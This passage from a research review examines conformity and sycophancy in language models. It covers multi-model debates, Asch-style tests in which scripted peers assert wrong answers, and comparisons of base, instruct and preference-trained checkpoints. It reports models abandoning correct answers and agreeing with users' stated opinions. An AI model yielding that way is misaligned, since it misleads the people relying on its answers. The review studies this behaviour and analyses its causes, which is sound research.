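Yao and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B, but they switched off the reasoning mode that Vamosi and Forkert left on, so the model could not work through a problem at length before replying. They also told each debater to use the others' solutions "as additional advice", while Vamosi and Forkert told the second model to scrutinise its opponent's solution and point out errors. Causal questions suit such scrutiny because a model can find a wrong formula or a faulty sum. A commonsense question, such as what reputation a short-lived product has, involves no calculation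 to check. This explanation fits Wynn and colleagues' results, in which debate did better on word problems than on CommonsenseQA.

None of these studies varied reasoning, instructions and type of question one at a time, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Vamosi and Forkert also had no self-correction condition. Bertalanič and Fortuna's models improved greatly on mathematics simply by trying again, and the causal debates gave models at least one more attempt at each disputed question. A fair test would let Qwen review its own first answer with the same instruction to look for flaws.

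Even in these successful debates, the models were more likely to yield to an opponent that stated high confidence, although they were generally as confident when wrong as when right. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence.

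## Twenty-three models facing unanimous peers

When researchers write the peers' answers themselves, they can present the same unanimous error on easy and hard questions. They can also test whether a model accepts a unanimous correct answer to a question it got wrong.

The design goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose experiments began in 1951, according to Swarthmore College's *1951 Psychologist Solomon Asch's Famous Experiments*. Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after Asch's accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports that they went along with the group on 32% of these trials. The task was easy, as a control group of 37 people who judged the lines without this pressure confirmed. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people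 and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when participants had money at stake.

Asch's participants were less compliant than this summary suggests. Three quarters of them gave in at least once, but the British Psychological Society points out that 95% also defied the group at least once. Many who went along said afterwards that they had been certain the group was wrong.

### Four scripted peers

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a version of this experiment on 23 open-weight instruct models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used 14,042 questions from MMLU, 427 from GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions) and 4,326 from SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers and no options to choose from).

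Each model first answered every question alone. It then received the question again in a new prompt that listed the answers of up to four "other AI assistants" but not the model's own earlier answer. The researchers invented these assistants and assigned them an arbitrary wrong option on multiple-choice questions and a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA. The table shows the average conformity of the 23 models, as a percentage of their initially correct answers.

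| What the peers asserted | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong peers and one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers, bare claim | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong peers, claiming certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers, giving a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Four wrong peers had more effect than one on all three tests, and one correct peer among them lowered conformity. When each peer said it was "absolutely certain", conformity fell on every test and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat such claims as grounds for suspicion, but tried only one wording. In Vamosi and Forkert's debates, models yielded more readily to a confident opponent, though that opponent also supplied an argument.

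The brief reason had almost no content. Each peer only added that its answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". This raised average conformity by 2.1 points on MMLU, 0.1 on GPQA and 3.2 on SimpleQA. On the two multiple-choice tests, conformity rose in only 14 of the 23 models for MMLU and 12 for GPQA, so adding a reason does not consistently persuade models more than a bare claim.

Any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, and the study has no condition that adds irrelevant text of similar length, so the switches alone don't show that the peers mattered. The answers that models switched to are better evidence. A model that switched at random among three wrong options would choose the peers' option a third of the time, but models that switched chose it 84% of the time on MMLU and 89% on GPQA.

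### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some of the correct answers that models gave up were probably guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so it makes about three wrong guesses for every lucky one. On GPQA, the models averaged 36.9% accuracy answering alone. If all their errors were failed guesses, they guessed wrong on 63.1% of questions and right on about another 21%, which is 57% of their correct answers. The same reasoning gives about 12% on MMLU.

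To reduce the effect of guessing, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept when it faced one wrong peer. Four wrong peers reversed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other correct answers. Guessing therefore explains only part of the conformity. The filter can keep lucky guesses, and it drops answers that the model knew but gave up easily. Because it selects answers that had already withstood some pressure, the 14.7% and 34.4% figures are probably too low for known answers in general.

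### Knowledge predicts conformity better than size

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On MMLU, four wrong peers led Yi-1.5-34B-Chat to give up 1.8% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat to give up 83.7%. Qwen3-32B, which several of the debate experiments used, gave up 18.8%. A model's conformity can also vary between tests. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat conformed least on both multiple-choice tests but gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

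More accurate models conformed less. The correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA, or −0.62 and −0.40 with the filter for lucky guesses. Conformity was not significantly correlated with the number of parameters a model uses at a time, either on MMLU (+0.01) or on the other tests.

The pattern is stronger across subjects. When Hussain and Nielbo averaged all 23 models' results for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.92. On SimpleQA, where models conformed most, accuracy barely predicted conformity (−0.17). Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that knowing more facts does not help a model check any particular one. On the same test, models gave up 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers but only 59.8% of those that were people's names.

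Two other studies partly support this account. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks and found that each model tended to conform most on the hardest tasks. The six models that averaged at least 70% accuracy when answering alone conformed 10.4% of the time, but across all twelve, average accuracy did not significantly predict conformity. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, exposed seven open-weight models to one dissenting peer at a time. Neither size nor certainty reliably predicted which models changed their answers. Some models that gave almost perfectly consistent answers when alone were among the easiest to persuade. Those models were not necessarily accurate, however, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

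### Resistance and receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo measure two rates, because a model that never changed its answer would have a conformity rate of zero but would also never correct its mistakes. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when all its peers are wrong. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers are right. On MMLU, the 23 models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity.

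Suppose a model disagrees with its four peers on 100 questions, and either the model or the peers are right on each. If the model is right on 50, it keeps about 37 of those answers and accepts about 30 of the peers' 50 correct ones, so it ends with 67 right. Always keeping its own answer or always following the peers would give 50. If the model is right on 80, it ends with 72 right, fewer than the 80 it would get by ignoring its peers.

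*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) gives the general condition. Its formula implies that interaction lowers accuracy when

share initially right × (1 − resistance) > share initially wrong × receptivity

The left side is the share of answers the model spoils, and the right side is the share it corrects. In the example with 80 right answers, the model spoils 20 and corrects 12.

### What instructions to stand firm cost

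Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways to make models resist wrong peers without giving the models room to reason. Four are instructions. Reflection tells the model to reconsider the question on its own merits, and Question Distillation tells it to ignore how the others framed their answers. Empowered Persona describes the model as a confident, independent expert. Anchored Reconsideration, which the researchers wrote themselves, tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right. The fifth, Devil's Advocate, gives one of the four peers a different wrong answer. The table shows the change in resistance and receptivity in percentage points. Its last row is for a method that does let the model reason.

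| Method | MMLU, resistance | MMLU, receptivity | GPQA, resistance | GPQA, receptivity | SimpleQA, resistance | SimpleQA, receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
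| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

All five methods lowered receptivity. Reflection raised resistance the most on MMLU, by 7.9 points, but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. In the example with 50 right answers on each side, it would reduce the model's final score from 67 to 64. If the model started with 80 right answers, Reflection would raise the score from 72 to 75, but ignoring the peers would give 80. If the average rates held for any mix of questions, Reflection would beat both the ordinary prompt and ignoring the peers only when the model was right in about 66% to 72% of disputes.

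Across the five methods and the ordinary prompt, average resistance falls as receptivity rises, and the six points lie close to a straight line. On MMLU, each point of receptivity lost corresponds to about half a point of resistance gained. Six averages alone would be weak evidence, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other tests.

Hussain and Nielbo argue that an instruction can make a model favour its own answer or its peers', but does not help it tell which is right. If right and wrong peers assert their answers in the same words, an instruction to distrust peers applies equally to both.

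The set-up made this result more likely. On multiple-choice questions, nearly all the models could output only a single letter, so a model told to reconsider could not do so in writing. Reflection and Question Distillation originally involved more than one turn, and those longer versions might work better.

### Where reasoning first helps

In the remaining method, the model read the peers' answers and then reasoned step by step, in up to 2,048 tokens, before answering. Across all of MMLU, this raised resistance by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, but neither change was statistically significant. The result was clearer when Hussain and Nielbo separated the 20 subjects whose answers a model can usually derive, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, from the 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

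On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points, from 70.7% to 77.9%, and receptivity by 9.6 points, from 62.9% to 72.5%. On the recall subjects, resistance rose by 0.9 points and receptivity fell by 1.3, both within the margin of error. A correct derivation gives the model evidence that does not come from its peers, which it can use to reject a wrong majority or accept a right one.

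On the other two tests, SimpleQA and GPQA, reasoning increased resistance but reduced receptivity, much as the instructions did. SimpleQA questions test facts that a model has to remember rather than derive. Many GPQA answers can be derived, but these models seldom managed it, and a faulty derivation can lead a model to reject a correct answer from its peers.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into two groups after seeing the pattern across the three tests, so the finding is less secure than if they had predicted it. A rater who knew only the written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and the difference between the groups also appeared in each half of the list. The interval for the gain in receptivity is wide, from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

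A more serious problem is that every model except gpt-oss-20b reasoned only when it could see its peers' answers. The models' "initially wrong" questions are the ones they missed when they had to answer immediately. With time to reason, they might have solved some of these unaided, but the study would count each one as a correction accepted from peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found large gains from a second attempt alone, so some of the 9.6 points may not come from receptivity, although reasoning would still have improved accuracy.

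### Is a model easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about peers in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered, read the answers of six scripted peers and answered again, with its first answer still in the conversation. The peers were unanimously right, unanimously wrong or mixed, with three giving the correct answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one.

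The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers with mixed peers and 62.9% with unanimous wrong peers, a rise of 47.3 points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with mixed peers and 51.5% with unanimous right peers, a rise of 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that agreement among peers misleads models much more than it helps them.

But the mixed group is not a neutral baseline, because the correct answer has three votes and every wrong answer has at most one. This already helps models correct their errors and keep their right answers, so comparing against it makes the benefit of unanimous right peers look smaller and the harm of unanimous wrong peers look larger. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) later ran a similar experiment on the same pool of questions, with a baseline that only asked the model to double-check its answer. The table compares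 the studies, counting every correct answer that models gave up, whatever they replaced it with.

| Study and condition | Correct answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, unanimous peers | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Hu and Qu, unanimous peers | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 25.1% | 59.6% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 58.9% | 70.0% |
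| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 82.2% | 94.3% |

In Hu and Qu's experiment, models asked to double-check their answers abandoned 10.3% of their correct ones and fixed 7.6% of their wrong ones. Unanimous peers raised losses by 47.1 percentage points and corrections by 47.9 beyond that baseline, so their added effect was about equal in both directions. Hussain and Nielbo's models corrected errors at a higher rate than they lost right answers on all three tests. Models are therefore not generally easier to mislead than to correct.

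None of these comparisons isolates the direction of influence, because the questions a model gets right are usually easier for it than those it gets wrong. The results also depend on which models are tested. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B lost 95.5% of its correct answers and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B lost 18.4% and fixed 5.0%.

The data do support the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. After a further prompt to reflect on the conversation, the models abandoned 41.2% of their correct answers when peers were wrong, down from 63.9%, but they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers, 33.4% instead of 52.7%. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect, reducing these shares to 36.5% and 32.5%.

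The fall in corrections seems to conflict with the benefit of reasoning on the derivable MMLU subjects. One likely reason is that these models also reasoned before their first answer. They had already got the questions they could solve by reasoning right, so correcting the remaining wrong answers depended more on accepting help from peers. The models could also still see their earlier reasoning, which may have made them less likely to change a wrong answer.

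When models that were already wrong faced unanimous wrong peers, they switched to the peers' different wrong answer in 56.8% of cases, compared with 20.7% under mixed peers. These switches leave accuracy unchanged, but they create agreement on a wrong answer and remove the disagreement that could have shown a reader the question was hard.

### An Asch test of frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six more capable models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. One sentence describes a surgeon who remained ______ despite the chaos in the emergency room.

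The model then chose among four words for the same blank, again 100 times: the two words under test and two fillers with a very different meaning. In further rounds, the prompt also listed answers from one, two, five or ten other participants, who all favoured whichever test word the model had chosen less often when answering alone. The conformity shift is the rise in that word's share of the model's choices.

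The shift depended on how plausible the word was. For words that the model had written by itself in at least 5% of the open trials, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. With ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words that the model had never written, the average shift against its favourite word was 30 points if the meaning was close, 24 if it was somewhat similar and zero if it was very different.

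In the sentence about the surgeon, GPT-6 Sol never chose "collected" over "composed" when it answered alone. It chose "collected" in 60% of trials when five participants did, but in only 10% when ten did. It never chose "distracted", however many participants favoured it. The average shift across the models changed little between five and ten participants.

A model that switches from "composed" to "collected" has not made a mistake, because either word fits. The models almost never conformed when the peers' word had a very different meaning, which is the closest match to Asch's obviously wrong lines. The study suggests that frontier models are easier to sway when several answers look reasonable, as often happens when people disagree about a hard question. It does not show that they abandon clearly correct answers under pressure. Testing whether they would also give up a correct fact for a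 plausible error would require questions with right and wrong answers.

### When following peers is rational

In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. People under informational influence treat others' answers as evidence about what is true, while people under normative influence try to meet others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. Asch's participants who conformed while certain that the group was wrong were responding to normative influence. A model that changes its answer because its peers seem well informed may be reasoning correctly, even if those peers are wrong.

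Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, which is odds of 9 to 1. Four peers give the opposite answer, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, each peer multiplies the odds of the opposite answer by 7/3, or about 30 for all four. The peers' answer is then about 77% likely to be right, so the model should switch. If the peers are copies that always make the same mistakes, they count as only one peer. The model's own answer is then still about 79% likely to be right, so the model should keep it.

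Hussain and Nielbo's prompt did not tell the models how accurate the other assistants were or whether their errors were independent. On SimpleQA, the models alone answered only 9.4% of questions correctly, so accepting an answer that four assistants agreed on was often sensible. The 71.0% conformity rate shows that wrong peers can do great harm, but it does not show that the models weighed the evidence badly. Hussain and Nielbo say that an agent with no evidence of its own should accept its peers' answer.

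A study that calls deference a fault has to show that the model had enough information to do better. It could state how reliable the peers are and how far their errors overlap, then compare the model's choices with the best choices given those probabilities. It should also test peers who are right as well as peers who are wrong, and measure how often the model changes its answer when nobody contradicts it.

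*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a similar design. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided medical, legal and investment cases. Each case gave the model one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers, and stated how often the clue and the advisers were right. The researchers estimated how much weight the models put on each piece of information, where 1 is the correct weight under probability theory.

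| Case | Stated reliability | Weight on own clue | Weight on AI advisers | Reliability implied by that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.56 | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

The last column converts the weight on AI advisers back into a probability. Models gave too little weight to fairly reliable advisers and too much to barely reliable ones. The paper compares the excess weight in the legal cases to normative influence. A simpler explanation is that the models adjusted too little to the stated figures and treated all advisers as right roughly 60% of the time. Reliability also varied with the subject of the case, so the legal setting could have affected the weights.

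Hu and Qu tested whether models distinguish independent peers from repetition. They inserted a wrong answer into the prompt, either as a bare sentence ("The answer is B") or as the answers of named speakers. In two small models, six speakers giving the wrong answer changed 62.7% of correct answers. The bare sentence changed 74.7% when it appeared six times and 91.6% when it appeared once. Models that weighed evidence properly should find the speakers more convincing, because six speakers could be six independent sources, while repeating a sentence adds no evidence. However, the models may have read the bare sentence as the official solution rather than somebody's opinion, in which case accepting it was not unreasonable.

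## Base models against instruct models: does preference training cause conformity?

If preference training taught models to give in to their peers, a base model should give in less than the instruct model made from it. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared the two in four model families and usually found that the base model gave in more. Models can therefore yield to peers without any preference training. In studies that follow models through each stage of training, whether preference training makes the problem worse depends on the kind of yielding.

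### The same questions before and after tuning

The questions came from the history, government and philosophy parts of MMLU. Kumarappan and Mujoo kept a question only if the model, when asked alone, gave the correct option a probability above 80%, which excludes most lucky guesses. For each question, they chose a wrong option and had three other small models each write two or three persuasive sentences in its favour. The tested model then saw the question, the three arguments and a statement that all three models agreed. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the model had to continue with a letter.

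They ran the comparison in three formats. The prompt either named the three peers, left them unnamed, or presented their arguments as the tested model's own earlier replies. The table shows how often each version yielded, in percent.

| Family | Named peers, base | Named peers, instruct | Unnamed peers, base | Unnamed peers, instruct | Own replies, base | Own replies, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
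| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 75.8 | 90.6 | 81.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 87.2 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5 | 15.2 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 56.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 92.1 | 43.2 |

These figures cover every question that each version could answer correctly, and the instruct versions could answer more of them. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly. On those, the base model yielded at least as often as the instruct model in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions were Mistral models. The rate for Qwen fell from 92.0% in the base model to 37.9% in the instruct model when the arguments appeared as its own replies, but was 4.8% in both when they came from named peers. The own-replies format is also an imperfect test of conformity, because a model can resist only by contradicting what appear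 to be its own earlier replies.

Kumarappan and Mujoo calculated the yield rates from the model's activations at a late layer, not from its printed answers. They checked whether the activations lay closer to those typical of the wrong letter or of the correct one. Activations halfway between would count as yielding about half the time, so some rates may overstate how often the printed letter would change. The peers clearly had an effect, though. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model studied most closely, three named peers lowered the probability of the correct letter by 76 percentage points on average.

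### What a statement of agreement adds

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yielded on 35.75% of questions when shown three unlabelled arguments for the wrong answer. Adding the line "All three perspectives above agree the answer is X" raised the rate to 81.00%. Also naming the peers did not raise the rate further.

However, the closing line both reports a consensus and states the wrong letter outright, which the prompt otherwise left to the arguments. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried other closing lines, some without any arguments, and the results help separate the two effects.

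| Closing line | Yield with three arguments | Yield with no arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.75% | |
| Another AI model said the answer is X | 40.25% | |
| The correct answer is X | 69.75% | 64.00% |
| There is widespread agreement that the answer is X | 67.75% | 35.50% |
| All three agree the answer is X | 81.00% | 30.25% |

A bare statement of the wrong answer accounts for 34 of the 45 points that the consensus line added. The mention of agreement contributes at most the other 11, and it was less than half as effective as the bare statement when there were no arguments to refer to. This agrees with Hu and Qu's finding that a wrong answer can overturn most correct ones even when it isn't attributed to anyone.

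The content of the arguments also matters. Unlabelled arguments that were deliberately nonsensical made the model yield on only 10.25% of questions, or on 45.50% when the consensus line was added. Roughly one in five of the persuasive arguments accidentally supported the correct answer, and leaving out the affected questions raised the yield rate for named peers from 75.75% to 85.23%.

### Where the peers' answer takes hold

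Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where in the network the peers' arguments change the answer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once on the question alone and once with the arguments included. They then repeated the second run, but at one layer they replaced the activations just before the answer with those from the first run. If this restores the correct answer, the arguments had already had their effect by that layer, and later layers do not repeat it.

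Replacing the activations at layers 10 to 12 (of 32) had no effect, because later layers could still draw on the arguments. Replacing them at layer 14 recovered 29 of the 76 points that the correct answer had lost, and at layer 16 it recovered 67. From layer 18 onwards it recovered nearly everything. The shift to the peers' answer therefore happens between layers 14 and 18. The effect came through attention, the part of each layer that lets one position in a text get information from others. The part that processes each position separately contributed nothing measurable. Mistral's instruct model showed the same pattern at the same layers.

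The wrong answer overtook the correct one at similar depths in the base and instruct versions, differing by no more than about two layers. This fits the view that tuning leaves an existing mechanism in place. But the evidence is modest, because a model needs attention to use anything in a prompt, including a correct answer.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also argue that peers suppress a model's own reasoning instead of activating a separate habit of deferring. They identified internal features that weakened or strengthened under pressure and reset them to their normal values. Resetting the weakened features lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for the strengthened ones. But it raised the probability of the correct answer by only 1.8 points, so it did not restore the model's original judgment. Suppression also may not occur in every model. In *Silent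 Dissent* (2026), the internal trace of the original premise was very faint in Llama agents that had given in to a majority, but in Qwen3.5-4B agents it was no weaker than when their peers agreed with them.

### One correct dissenter

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yielded less often when one of the three wrong peers was replaced with one that argued for the correct answer. The rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25% when the arguments came in the user's turn, from 97.75% to 24.50% when they appeared as the model's own replies, and from 97.75% to 44.25% when they appeared as the output of a software tool. In the user's turn, a peer that disagreed and named the correct answer without arguing for it still lowered the rate to 13.25%.

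Activation patching suggests that a dissenting peer acts at the same layers as peer pressure. On a sample of 50 questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo copied activations from the run with a dissenter into the run where all peers gave the same wrong answer. At layers 14 to 18, this raised the probability of the correct answer from 18% to 60%, about three quarters of the gain from copying activations from a run with the question alone.

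Hussain and Nielbo found a much smaller effect when one of four scripted peers gave the correct answer. Conformity fell by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, 8.8 on GPQA and 16 on SimpleQA. The drop was smaller partly because conformity on MMLU started at 22.8%, so it could not fall by 54 points. But the proportional drop was also smaller, about a third on MMLU compared with 93% for Llama in the user's turn.

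The number of peers does not explain the gap, because Llama yielded on only 12.75% of questions with three wrong peers and one correct one, down from 80.25% with four wrong peers. A more likely reason is that Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions the model could answer reliably, so it could recognise the dissenter's answer as right. Hussain and Nielbo's starting pool included lucky guesses, where the model had little basis for favouring the dissenter's correct answer. Their prompts also had no line announcing a consensus. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, a dissenter makes such a line false, so adding a dissenter presumably removed a strong source of pressure as well as supplying the right answer.

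The opening "The correct answer is (" also seems to enlarge the effect. Without it, one correct peer among four lowered yielding from 68.00% to 36.25%, a drop of about 32 points, compared with 67.5 points with the opening. The measurement without the opening is fragile because it depends on which questions are used to learn what each answer's activations look like. With 2,000 questions instead of 400, the method registered yielding in 38.5% of cases even when all four peers were right.

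Disagreement among peers does not help much by itself. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), peers who gave varied answers did little harm to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while unanimous wrong peers lowered its accuracy significantly. But when Hussain and Nielbo had one of four peers give a different wrong answer, 14 of their 23 models kept fewer correct MMLU answers than before. A developer adding a dissenter therefore needs one that is likely to be right, but a developer who could identify that model would have less use for the other peers.

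### Is a yielding base model conforming?

If a prompt contains three passages supporting option B and a statement that all three agree, then ends with "The correct answer is (", B is a sensible continuation whether or not it is true. The high yield of base models may show only that they are good at continuing such texts. An instruct model may be doing the same thing, which would support Kumarappan and Mujoo's view that the weakness comes from pretraining. The test would then be measuring something simpler than deference to a group.

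The lower yield of some instruct models is ambiguous as well. In Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, the key distinction is between how firmly a model holds an answer and how strongly a suggestion moves it. They measure firmness by the model's lead:

lead = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

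The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead, and the suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 82% to the correct option and 6% to each wrong option, a lead of 2.6. Its instruct version assigns 99.1% and 0.3%, a lead of 5.8. Both would pass Kumarappan and Mujoo's filter. With a push of 4 on both models, the suggested wrong answer becomes 4 times as likely as the correct one in the base model, but the correct answer remains 6 times as likely as the suggested one in the instruct model.

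In 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, tuning multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20 but did not generally shrink the push. Accuracy changed little on most tests. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) also found, in six model families, that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer in their answers rather than reducing the effect of the push. Some of the apparent protection in Kumarappan and Mujoo's instruct models may therefore come from greater certainty, which would also make them slower to accept a correction.

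### Checkpoints after each stage of training

Comparing a base model with its instruct version cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because the instruct version has also had supervised tuning. A few developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage. The studies that use these checkpoints test whether a model yields to a user or to a claim in the prompt, not to a group of models, so they are only indirect evidence about conformity.

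*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three kinds of sycophancy. The table gives the average over the three models, in percent.

| Behaviour | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
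| Validating the user in personal matters | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

The large changes came with supervised tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. However, models that had already gone through preference training wrote some of the supervised examples, so preference training could have influenced the results at the supervised stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

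The first row conflicts with the findings of Yao, Parihar and colleagues. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model abandoned more of its answers. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues used longer rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, and had a judge model grade free-form replies, though many of the base models' replies were malformed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

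Their study found that base models were already swayed when a claim such as "I think the answer is B" appeared in the prompt with the question, and that a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. Tuning changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their order. Only tuned models gave up a stated answer when the user objected. This tendency was already present after supervised tuning, and the preference stage then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

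Preference training can still cause conformity directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate was 12% after supervised tuning and 32% after DPO. Much of the DPO data paired a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

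Few of these answers involved pushback. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly backing down. Qwen3-32B is much more prone to give in than Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 apparently learned the difference from ordinary answers. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a wide range of models, the rate of giving in fell slightly at the same stage. Retraining Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled the rate. The effect of preference training depends heavily on which models write the examples.

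Even the base model is an uncertain starting point for these comparisons, because developers now often include instruction-style data before tuning officially begins. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. They presented each checkpoint with a moral verdict as its own, then had a user dispute it. OLMo 3 yielded more often after a dispute than after a neutral reply, and this gap grew from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when instruction-style data entered the mix but before supervised tuning. Across the models, the gap typically changed by 11 points, in either direction, from base to final model.

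Huang and Cai found that later training stages play a clearer role in determining which questions a model yields on. The preference-trained checkpoint predicted most of the final model's pattern, while the base model predicted little of it, and models tuned differently from the same base yielded on different questions. A base model and its instruct version can therefore have similar average yield rates but yield on very different questions.

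### Peers, users and the amplification theory

The amplification theory of Shapira and colleagues assumes that a model already agrees some of the time before preference training, as base models that yield do. The theory is also consistent with models yielding less often after tuning, because training can reduce agreement where correction earns a higher reward. Moreover, the theory concerns agreement with users, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruct models only on agreement with peers in the prompt.

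Their results contradict the stronger claim that preference training is the source of the tendency. They are harder to reconcile with *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that base models generally give in to misleading cues much less than instruct models do. One cue was a fake earlier reply by the model, which resembles the format in which Kumarappan and Mujoo's base models gave in most. No study has yet run both tests on the same models.

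Blank and colleagues' experiment also shows that the general conclusion of *Not Just RLHF*, that alignment reduces the weakness instead of causing it, does not apply to every kind of yielding. This matters for debates because a debater has usually committed to an answer by the time its peers contradict it, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo's models read their peers' responses before answering. The debater's situation is closer to facing a user's objection, which is where tuning most clearly made models give way. A base model's weakness in a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much preference training contributes to a collapsed debate.

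## Who speaks first: order effects in debates between models

Models that answer a question at the same time all answer independently, but when they take turns, only the first speaker does. The speaking order can therefore change the outcome even if the models and the question stay the same. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it is better to speak first or last. This seems to depend on whether a later speaker is free to change its position, and on who decides the debate.

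### One strong model and two weaker ones

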